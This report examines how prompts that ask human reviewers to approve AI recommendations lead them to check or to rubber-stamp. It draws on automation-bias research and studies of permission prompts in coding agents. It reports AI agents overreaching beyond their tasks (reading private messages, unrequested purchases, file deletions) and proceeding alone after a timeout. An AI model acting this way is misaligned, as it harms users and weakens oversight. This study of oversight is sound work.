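# Giving human reviewers of AI recommendations a few options, each with a short reason

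## What a decision prompt asks of its reviewer

AI systems now do multi-step office and technical work, such as processing invoices or changing software, and some steps need a person's decision. A decision prompt is the screen or message an AI system uses to get that decision, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. Companies keep reviewers because the system can be wrong and some of its actions are hard to undo. In some fields, a law or an auditor also requires a named person to be accountable for the outcome.

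The simplest prompt takes a yes or a no. Alternatively, the system can show a few courses of action, each with a brief reason, and wait for the reviewer to pick one. This list is meant to make reviewers compare the options with the facts instead of just pressing yes. But reviewers can click the first option as quickly as a yes button, and a fluent reason beside it may make that even easier. Whether a list makes reviewers weigh the case or only helps them approve it faster depends on how many options it has, whether reviewers can decline all of them, what the reasons contain, and the order in which everything appears.

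### One invoice, three prompts

For example, suppose a manufacturer orders 200 valves on 20 May at €40 each, €8,000 in all. The supplier then raises its price to €46 for orders placed from 1 June. All 200 valves arrive, but the supplier mistakenly applies the new price and invoices €9,200. The manufacturer's AI system, which matches invoices against purchase orders, finds the €1,200 excess. It has no authority to settle the matter, so it sends a question to a clerk in accounts payable.

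The clerk can pay in full, pay the undisputed €8,000 and query the rest, or hold the whole payment until the supplier explains. The invoice is due in four days, and interest accrues under the contract after that. The date of the order makes the partial payment the right choice, and the clerk can find that date in the case file, one click from the prompt.

An approve-or-reject prompt shows the clerk a question such as "Pay invoice for €9,200?" and two buttons. Answering "no" stops the payment but doesn't specify what should happen next. Software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files) widely use this form for permissions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives developers a sample in which Claude asks before creating or deleting a file; the user types "y" to allow the action, and any other input denies it. The same guide describes more specific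 replies, such as approving with changes, or refusing and telling Claude what to do instead. In *Codex App Server*, the documentation of the interface to OpenAI's coding agent, a request to run a command can include an optional reason. The possible answers include accepting once, accepting for the whole session, declining and cancelling.

Adding an explanation to a single recommendation gives the clerk a claim to test, as in "Pay €9,200. The amount matches the supplier's current price list." The clerk still has to think of the alternatives, and one who has never made a partial payment may not think of that option.

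The list removes that difficulty by showing the clerk that partial payment is possible. This report calls the options shown to the reviewer the option set. The short text beside an option is a per-option reason if it gives an argument for the option, an argument against it, or a consequence of choosing it. However, the list gives the clerk more to read, and because the AI system drew it up, the clerk may never think of a course of action that it left out.

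A prompt is a forced choice when the reviewer can answer it only by picking one of the listed options, however many there are. A yes-or-no window with no third button is a forced choice. So is a list of four options, unless it includes a line for free text.

### Scanning and deliberating

A clerk can answer any of these prompts by scanning or by deliberating. Scanning means choosing from surface cues, such as an option's position, its label or the system's recommendation, without checking them against the case. Deliberating means comparing the options with the facts of the case before choosing. On the invoice prompt, a clerk who scans clicks the option the system recommends, while one who deliberates opens the file, notices two prices, and looks for the order date to work out which applies.

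Scanning is a fault only when the case needed checking. Suppose that the excess on another invoice is 30 cents of rounding. Five minutes of a clerk's time would cost more than the worst possible error. Scanning is sensible when a system has a long record of being right about a certain kind of case and someone can easily reverse a bad decision.

The clerk has to know which kind of case this is before checking it. If the prompt reads "invoice exceeds purchase order" for both the rounding error and the wrong price, the clerk has no grounds for treating them differently and will probably get into the habit of checking both the same way. The habit is also hard for anyone else to notice, since a clerk who scanned and a clerk who deliberated may press the same button.

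Deliberating takes effort partly because working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while people use it, is small. George Miller's 1956 article, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, made seven items the well-known figure for the span of immediate memory. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when people cannot rehearse the items or group them into larger units. Cognitive load is the combined demand that a task places on working memory and attention.

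Cowan's limit of four applies to the facts a clerk has to remember when moving between windows, not to the number of options listed, since those stay on the screen. In the invoice case, the facts are the old price, the new price, the date of the order and the date of the increase. Those four facts reach the limit before the clerk considers any options, though an experienced clerk may group them into one familiar pattern, "new price on an old order", and have room for more.

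Lower load is also not good in itself. Putting the two dates side by side makes them easier to compare, but a note reading "amount verified" reduces the clerk's work by giving a reason to skip checking the amount.

### Two ways to be wrong about a recommendation

Suppose the AI system recommends payment in full. This is wrong for the order of 20 May, but it would be right if the manufacturer had placed the same order on 5 June, because the new price would then apply. The clerk can follow or reject the recommendation in either case, so there are four possible outcomes.

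| | Clerk follows "pay in full" | Clerk rejects "pay in full" |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** (order of 5 June) | The supplier receives the correct €9,200 | Underreliance: a valid invoice goes unpaid or part-paid |
| **AI wrong** (order of 20 May) | Overreliance: the company pays €1,200 too much | The clerk catches the error |

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other information.

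The two errors need to be counted separately because reviewers who make different errors can have the same accuracy. In an invented example, the AI is right on 90 of 100 invoices. One clerk follows every recommendation and ends with 90 correct decisions and ten cases of overreliance. A second clerk catches all ten of the AI's errors and picks the right alternative each time, but also overrules ten correct recommendations, and so ends with 90 correct decisions too. The first clerk added nothing to what the AI would have done alone, while the second caught its errors but distrusted it too much. Adherence, the share of cases in which the reviewer's answer matches the AI's, is 100% for the first clerk and 80% for the second. But nobody could tell from adherence which clerk was doing the better job without knowing which recommendations were right.

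A set of three options complicates the table more than a yes-or-no prompt does, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation must still choose correctly between the other two. The clerk who refuses to pay €9,200 but holds the whole payment has caught the AI's error and made another, because the undisputed €8,000 will now be late. If the list marks no recommendation, the clerk has none to follow, but an analyst can still compare the clerk's answer with the option the system would have chosen, provided the system recorded it.

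### Option lists in current software

Several developers of AI agents now supply the list as a ready-made component. Claude can call Anthropic's version, AskUserQuestion, in the middle of a task. According to Anthropic's *Agent SDK reference*, the manual for its software kit for building agents on Claude, each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each. Each question has a header of at most 12 characters, and each option has a label of one to five words and a description. The developer's application shows the questions and options to the user and returns the selection. Claude writes the questions and options, and developers cannot add their own questions to that flow.

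The description field is defined as "Explanation of what this option means", which is different from a reason to choose or avoid the option. Claude can put a reason there, but a description that only spells out the label fits the definition equally well.

Google's *Ask User Tool* documents a close relative for Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in the command line. It too takes one to four questions, with two to four options for each multiple-choice question, and it requires a "brief explanation" beside every option. Google's own sample asks which database the user would like. Beside PostgreSQL stands "Powerful, open source object-relational database system", and beside SQLite "C-library that implements a SQL database engine." Both descriptions are accurate. Neither helps a person with a particular project to choose, except perhaps for the word "powerful", which favours one side without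 connecting it to anything the project needs. (The tool no longer reaches everyone: Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* dates the end of Gemini CLI for individual, AI Pro and AI Ultra accounts to June 18, 2026, while Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) promises continued access through paid keys.)

These tools differ more in whether users can answer outside the listed options than in how many options they list. Anthropic says Claude's options will not always cover what users want, and advises developers to display an extra "Other" choice that accepts text. The application has to supply that choice, so two products built on the same tool can differ in whether the user must pick a listed option. Anthropic's sample program lets the user type a number or any text, including "i don't know". LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, from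 a widely used framework for building agents, makes "Other" available on every multiple-choice question. OpenAI's experimental equivalent, which allows one to three questions per request, has a free-form option that can be turned on for each question.

If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, perhaps because they are in a meeting, the agent may go ahead without them. According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the documentation of a similar tool in another agent, a question expires after 900 seconds by default, and the agent then "continues with its best judgment". The output of AskUserQuestion likewise has a field for cases in which the dialog closed automatically after inactivity.

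Another reason for caution is that a format that works well for questions of preference may not work for reviewing recommendations, where the facts of the case decide the answer. Anthropic describes AskUserQuestion as a way to settle tasks with several valid approaches, so that Claude can match the user's preferences instead of guessing. Requests for permission to act go through a separate approve-or-reject prompt. A user choosing between two databases can pick the familiar name and be right, because the question is only about preference, but the clerk has to find out whether an invoice is correct. Some software already uses the question format for approvals. When an app's tool call has side effects, the OpenAI interface may request approval through its question tool, with options such as Accept, Decline and Cancel.

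### The invoice prompt, first version

Here is how a careless design might put the invented case to the clerk, within the limits that AskUserQuestion and Google's tool set on labels and options:

> **Over order**
> Invoice 2291 exceeds the purchase order. How should we proceed?
>
> 1. **Pay in full (Recommended)**: The supplier is reliable, and the amount matches its current price list.
> 2. **Pay undisputed part**: Pays the part that is not in dispute.
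> 3. **Hold payment**: Puts the payment on hold.

The clerk has to pick one of the three options to close the window. The window has no text field and no button for asking the colleague who placed the order.

Everything in this prompt is true. The supplier is reliable, and €46 is its current price. But only the option to pay in full comes with a reason. The descriptions of the other two options just repeat their labels, which a developer would miss by checking only that each field contains text. The prompt also omits the size of the excess and both dates, so even a careful clerk cannot tell from it that the order came before the price increase.

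## Why reviewers scan and what makes them deliberate

The clerk in the invoice case has to look up only one date, in a file one click away, to see that "Pay in full" is wrong. The clerk may still press the recommended option without looking. They may be relying on the recommendation instead of other evidence, checking may take more effort than it is worth to them, or they may have seen the same kind of prompt so often that they no longer read it. These causes usually occur together, but a remedy for one may not fix the others.

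### Following the aid instead of the instruments

Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers. Half flew with the computer, and the other half, who had only their flight instruments, did better.

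People using an aid make two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice when other available information contradicts it. In the invoice case, a clerk who clicks "Pay in full" while the file shows an order date of 20 May makes a commission error. If the AI system fails to flag the excess, a clerk who would have noticed it when matching invoices by hand may make an omission error. Overlooking an option that the list leaves out is also an omission error.

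The NASA report *Automation* compares performance on the same events with and without an aid, and attributes at least the omission errors to having the aid rather than to a general tendency toward complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it made no error. If a system is right often enough, reviewers can therefore miss more of its errors and still do better overall with it than without it.

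Medical studies have found the same two errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software failed to flag, and they acted on alerts that were clinically incorrect. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. They evidently rejected it in the rest, so people can and often do resist automation bias. The bias also occurs with newer tools. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong.

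Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), argued that these errors occur because people with several tasks at once attend to the ones no machine is handling. On this account, a clerk who answers prompts between phone calls will scan more than one who sets aside an hour for them. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), reviewed 40 studies and found that people with only one task show the bias too, typically in diagnosis, when the aid's output is hard to verify. Their finding is more useful to someone designing a prompt, who can't control the reviewer's other work but can make a recommendation easier to check.

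But the evidence for both explanations is mixed. In the prescribing study, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the number of automation errors, although the researchers had expected both to. The researchers also concluded that the interventions tested so far, including those that focus on verification, have had little success. A simpler screen and a quieter office may be worth having for other reasons, but they are not a reliable way to remove the bias.

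Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because, they argue, it can misdescribe why people err with computer support and so lead to ineffective fixes. They write that the favoured responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of the causes. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on two-person crews and solo performers partly supports this. Training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One plausible reason is that trained people know to doubt a recommendation, but have nothing to doubt when the aid gives no recommendation. The crews were also as likely as the solo performers to make both errors, so a second clerk checking each invoice may not catch what the first missed.

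### What a check is worth to the person who makes it

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the advantages and drawbacks of working through a task against those of relying on the AI. They ran five experiments in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake, which suggests that it isn't simply a fixed feature of human thinking.

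A simplified version of the account gives a rule for when a reviewer has reason to check:

> chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss to the reviewer > cost of the check

Suppose the AI's recommendation is wrong for 2% of invoices, and opening the file to compare the dates reveals 60% of those errors. If a missed error costs the clerk the equivalent of €20 in rework and embarrassment, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × €20 = €0.24 to the clerk. If the check takes effort worth €0.30, the clerk skips it. But an average missed error costs the employer €500, so the same check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × €500 = €6.00 to the employer, twenty times its cost.

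With these figures, the clerk has reason to check only when the AI is wrong more than 2.5% of the time, but the employer would want a check whenever the AI's error rate is above 0.1%. Between those two rates, the clerk will skip checks that the employer would want.

A more accurate AI system can make this worse. Suppose an earlier version was wrong on 50 out of 1,000 invoices. A check was then worth €0.60 to the clerk, so the clerk checked every invoice, caught 30 of the errors and missed 20. The new version is wrong on only 20 invoices, but the clerk has stopped checking, so all 20 errors get through and the company loses as much money as before.

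The rule also helps compare remedies. A designer can lower the cost of the check by putting the order date and the date of the price increase side by side in the prompt. If the check then costs €0.05, the clerk has reason to do it even though the benefit is still only €0.24. The chance of catching an error matters too. The first version of the invoice prompt omits both dates, so even a clerk who rereads it three times has almost no chance of finding the mistake. Rereading is worth nothing there, however large the loss would be, and threatening the clerk with consequences wouldn't change this.

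Making reviewers accountable raises the loss to them, but its effect may be less simple than the arithmetic implies. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. An employer also can't easily produce that feeling, even though it can impose a penalty.

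Penalties can also push reviewers to reject correct recommendations. The rule counts the errors that a check catches, but a clerk who checks will sometimes misread the file and overrule a correct recommendation. If this happens with 1% of correct recommendations and costs the clerk €20 each time, the expected loss per check is 0.98 × 0.01 × €20, or about €0.20. The check is then worth only €0.04. If the employer punishes missed errors but not needless refusals, the clerk can avoid punishment by refusing more often, and valid invoices go unpaid.

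Clerks don't do this arithmetic or know that the error rate is 2%. They go by experience, which can mislead them because they rarely hear about errors in the paid invoices they approved. At a 2% error rate, a clerk who has approved 200 recommendations has probably let through about four mistakes. If nobody has mentioned any of them, the clerk will reasonably conclude that the system is nearly always right.

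### Approving by habit

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

Neither figure shows that users are scanning. Most of the requests are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reviewer approves safe requests too. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so users of the same product do sometimes disagree with what it proposes. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and some of those rejections are surely matters of taste.

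Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is more informative because it used a request that the testers should have refused. Partway through each coding session, in an environment set up for the study, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

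That decline fits the idea that repetition wears attention down. But even early in the session about 83% of the dangerous commands got through, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may have brought the habit from their ordinary work. They also had little to lose, since the code wasn't their own, and the cost-benefit account predicts less checking then. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product, an automated classifier that decides which actions may go ahead. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

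Practitioners describe their own habits somewhat more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought reviewing everything defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

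In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Many practitioners therefore seem to sort requests at a glance and read the ones that look risky. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on the prompt making the risk visible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

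Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. So in most of the 105 cases, users had stopped reviewing individual actions and would not have seen better-worded prompts.

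These counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because people post about files an agent deleted but not about deletions they refused. The 290 reports also include 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. User review was seldom the only cause. The AI model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, and the software that carries out its commands contributed in 218.

### Writing the rules in advance

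If people stop reading prompts while they work, letting them decide beforehand what to allow seems sensible. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

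One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent them the other ten to review, including all seven that overreached. A third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The prompts described each action in plain language without recommending a choice.

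| Group | Participants | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved at prompts | All overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 59.6% |
| AI model screened actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 39.6% |

The people asked to approve each action let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions but 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they could tell the two apart to a considerable extent. Approval also varied widely between actions. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, but some participants may have been happy with the phone call. That would make part of the 40.3% a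 difference of opinion about what an assistant should do.

After statistical adjustment, participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule writers mostly postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came back as prompts. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would not have blocked any action the tasks required.

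It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much more. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this. The comparison at the prompts is also uneven, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the people who answered were the more permissive ones. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers after the initial random assignment to bring that group closer in size to the others. The session took about eleven minutes, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk.

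Reviewers who receive fewer questions may not answer them more carefully. The group with the AI screen answered ten prompts instead of eighteen, but approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 40.3% among people who answered all eighteen. This casts some doubt on the idea that repetition is the main problem, though eighteen prompts may be too few for a habit to form, since the lowest refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment came after fifty or more.

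### Fast reviewers who are right

An experienced clerk might see "new price on an old order" in two seconds and choose the partial payment. The clerk has still deliberated, so a short reading time alone doesn't show that someone scanned. An expert might even scan in the strict sense and do it successfully, for instance by stopping only at invoices from the two suppliers that always cause trouble.

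If most fast reviewers were like this, much of the concern about scanning would be misplaced. Evidence for that would be a group of experienced reviewers who answer quickly, reject wrong recommendations as often as their slower colleagues, and don't reject more of the right ones. The evidence would be stronger if they did as well on the two-hundredth prompt as on the tenth.

Existing research gives only limited grounds for expecting this. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots describing how they had reached their decisions tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. Experts know what information normally accompanies a problem, which may lead them to believe they saw it. A clerk who sincerely reports checking the order date may be making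 the same mistake.

Reviewers may also lose their expertise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must intervene. A clerk who has spent two years only approving an AI system's invoice matches has had little practice matching invoices. Mitchell and her colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an AI system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads fluently, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

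They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for authorisation in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep track of. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting is harder, not that people won't manage it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is also weaker than the evidence for missed errors. Some of it is self-reported, and some comes from other kinds of work, such as an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

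### Which questions deserve a person

Whichever cause matters most, each unnecessary question uses attention the reviewer may need for a later one, so a company should decide which questions to send to a person before deciding how to word them. The cost-benefit rule gives a rough test if the company uses its own losses in place of the clerk's. For an excess of 30 cents, a check is worth at most 0.02 × 0.6 × €0.30, less than half a cent, against a cost of €0.30. For an excess of €1,200, it is worth €14.40. The system should pay the first invoice without asking and send the second to the clerk.

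Removing the trivial questions also gives the clerk more reason to check. Suppose the clerk gets 1,000 questions a month and the system's recommendation is wrong in 20. If 900 of the questions are about rounding differences and contain two of the errors, the company can apply the recommendations for those automatically and accept the loss of a few cents. The remaining 100 questions contain 18 errors. A check is now worth 0.18 × 0.6 × €20 = €2.16 to the clerk, well above its cost, and the clerk will find errors often enough to remember why checking is worthwhile.

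Whether a loss can be undone also matters. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell if the user had recovered from the harm, 40% described damage that was at least partly permanent. Their proposed file system holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together at the end. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do without approval, and grouping related actions for a single review. They recommend cognitive forcing functions too, which are steps that make a reviewer think before accepting a recommendation, but these take effort every time and would soon become a nuisance on a 30-cent difference.

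Automated screening also makes errors. In its earlier account, Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The company said the classifier was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high, and it still recommends such review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its comparison with the 1,053 testers shows that the classifier outperforms people who are barely looking. That experiment could not show how the classifier compares with a reviewer who has few prompts, relevant knowledge and a reason to care.

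Passing on only the doubtful cases is also not enough. Seven of the ten prompts that reached Yan's second group were about overreaching actions, and participants still approved nearly half of them. The prompts used the same neutral descriptions as in the other groups, which did not mark any action as outside the assigned task. On the invoice prompt, a line such as "The supplier raised its price on 1 June; this order is dated 20 May" would show the clerk why this invoice needs a decision and give the two dates that settle it.

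## Choosing how many options to show

Each extra option shown to a reviewer makes it more likely that the right answer is on the list, but it also gives the reviewer more to read and more ways to choose wrongly. Anthropic and Google both cap their question tools at four options. The usual arguments for a cap come from reaction-time experiments and research on shoppers, and neither fits a decision prompt very well.

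### Lamps and jam

Designers who want short menus often cite Hick's law. In 1952 the psychologist William Edmund Hick timed how long people took to press the key that matched a lit lamp. They took longer when there were more lamps, but each added lamp made less difference than the one before:

> T = b × log₂(n + 1)

T is the average reaction time, n is the number of equally likely lamps, and b is a constant that varies with the person and the task. The added 1 allows for not knowing whether any lamp will light. If b is 0.15 seconds, roughly the value in such experiments, a person takes an average of 0.24 seconds to react with two lamps, 0.35 with four and 0.48 with eight.

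On these figures, going from two options to four adds about a tenth of a second, which hardly matters to anyone approving invoices. Hick's law also describes people who know at sight which key goes with which lamp. A clerk looking for the button marked "Recommended" is in much the same position, so the law describes scanning fairly well. But a clerk who deliberates has to read the options, and reading time grows in proportion to the text. At four words a second, two options of 20 words each take ten seconds to read and four take twenty, not counting the time spent on the file itself.

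The other argument is choice overload, the idea that too many options make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams and gave a discount coupon to everyone who stopped. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but 3% of those who stopped there bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

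Later evidence made the effect look much less dependable. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that a larger assortment had an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically zero. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in a German supermarket, with 504 shoppers compared with 249 in the original, and found no harm from the larger display.

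An average near zero can hide real effects in both directions, and the experiments' results did vary by more than chance would explain. People with expertise or clear preferences tended to do better with more options. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four conditions that affect whether overload occurs: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of what they want, and what they are trying to achieve. Later meta-analyses disagree about the overall effect. If the four conditions also apply to approvals, three options could be too many for a new clerk who is being interrupted, but easy for someone who has settled a hundred similar invoices.

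But these experiments are of little help in deciding whether a prompt should have two options or four. In the studies that Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled, the "small" assortments averaged seven options and the large ones 34. Most of the experiments measured satisfaction or whether people chose anything, and a few measured how much they consumed. None of those measures shows whether someone found the correct answer, as the clerk must.

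### One drug or two

A dispute in medicine is closer to the reviewer's situation, because it concerns professionals choosing between an existing plan and one or more alternatives. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed family physicians in Ontario a case about a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain, and 287 replied. The physicians had to decide whether to start a new medication. Half of them, chosen at random, could prescribe one drug, and 72% did. The other half could prescribe either of two similar drugs, and only 53% prescribed one.

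With the second drug available, the share of physicians who prescribed nothing rose from 28% to 47%. This is surprising because a second drug gives physicians another reason to prescribe, and anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some physicians found it hard to choose between the drugs and so started neither. They found similar patterns among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding which patients should have surgery first, and among Ontario legislators deciding whether to close a hospital, although only 41 legislators took part. According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, the researchers called such effects "often mild". Redelmeier suggested that doctors identify their second choice and check that the first is better.

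The finding became influential, and Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, reported that it had been cited 622 times. But Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, sent an osteoarthritis case to physicians affiliated with Indiana University Medical Center and found no overall difference among the 192 who replied. They did find the 1995 pattern among physicians who did not supervise students, of whom 33.3% put off a decision when there was one drug and 63% when there were two. Among supervisors, the difference was in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. Because the overall result was null, the subgroup result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

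The most recent of the three studies, which Collins also co-authored, is *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025). It presented two cases to 402 primary care physicians in the United States. The first was an updated version of the 1995 hip case, and this time offering a second drug made physicians more likely to prescribe.

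| Hip case | Physicians | Prescribed with one drug on offer | Prescribed with two on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 287 | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray | 192 | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Altinger and colleagues | 402 | 57.5% | 67.8% |

The second case looks more like a decision prompt. A patient with back pain asks for another three days of oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician starts the order, an alert suggests one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. Physicians in the control group saw one alternative, and the others saw two, three or four. In the control group, 30.5% switched from the opioid, compared with 56.4% of the others.

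Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one and 62.1% when they saw two or more. After adjustment, the odds of choosing an alternative were 1.90 times as high with two or more (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). Women made up 58.0% of the control group and 41.1% of the other, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce. Some of the gap may have arisen when the data manager removed 49 physicians who had answered too quickly or failed attention checks. It may not have affected prescribing, but it is a reason to repeat the trial.

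### Did the extra options change anyone's judgement?

Altinger and colleagues chose alternative drugs with similar risks and benefits, randomized which ones each physician saw, and told the physicians that there was no single right answer. This isolated the effect of the number of options. It also meant that the trial could measure uptake, the share of physicians who left the existing plan, but not whether they judged the case correctly.

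Uptake can rise even if nobody thinks any harder. Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, is a simple model of this. Each option has a weight that reflects its appeal, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. In the back-pain case, let the opioid have a weight of 1 and each anti-inflammatory drug a weight of v. The control group gives the value of v:

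> v / (1 + v) = 0.305, so v = 0.305 / 0.695 ≈ 0.44

With n equally attractive alternatives, the chance that a physician picks one of them is n × v / (1 + n × v). For two alternatives with v = 0.44, that is 0.88 / 1.88, or 47%.

| Alternatives to the opioid | Predicted from the control group | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (used to set v) | 30.5% (61 of 200) |
| 2 | 47% | 55.2% (37 of 67) |
| 3 | 57% | 58.8% (40 of 68) |
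| 4 | 64% | 55.2% (37 of 67) |

The model predicts that about 113 of the 202 physicians who saw more than one alternative would switch, and 114 did. So the whole increase in the back-pain case is about what we would expect if physicians had spread their choices over more options, each as attractive as before.

The shape of the increase fits the predictions less well, since the observed percentages stay level from two alternatives to four while the predicted ones rise. But with fewer than 70 physicians in each group, each observed percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, and all three predictions fall within that margin. The trial therefore can't distinguish a steady rise from a jump at two alternatives followed by no change.

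The prediction is also doubtful in theory, because the axiom treats every option as a separate competitor, which fails when options are near copies. Suppose someone splits their trips evenly between a car and a red bus. If the bus company painted half its buses blue, they would still drive as often, but the axiom predicts that the car's share would fall from a half to a third. A physician who first decides between an opioid and an anti-inflammatory, and only then picks a drug, resembles this traveller. If all the physicians had decided in that way, uptake would have stayed at about 30% however many drugs the alert listed. It nearly doubled, so many of them must have decided differently. Altinger and colleagues suggest that listing several drugs of one kind may have made that kind more noticeable, or led physicians to think it was the recommended treatment.

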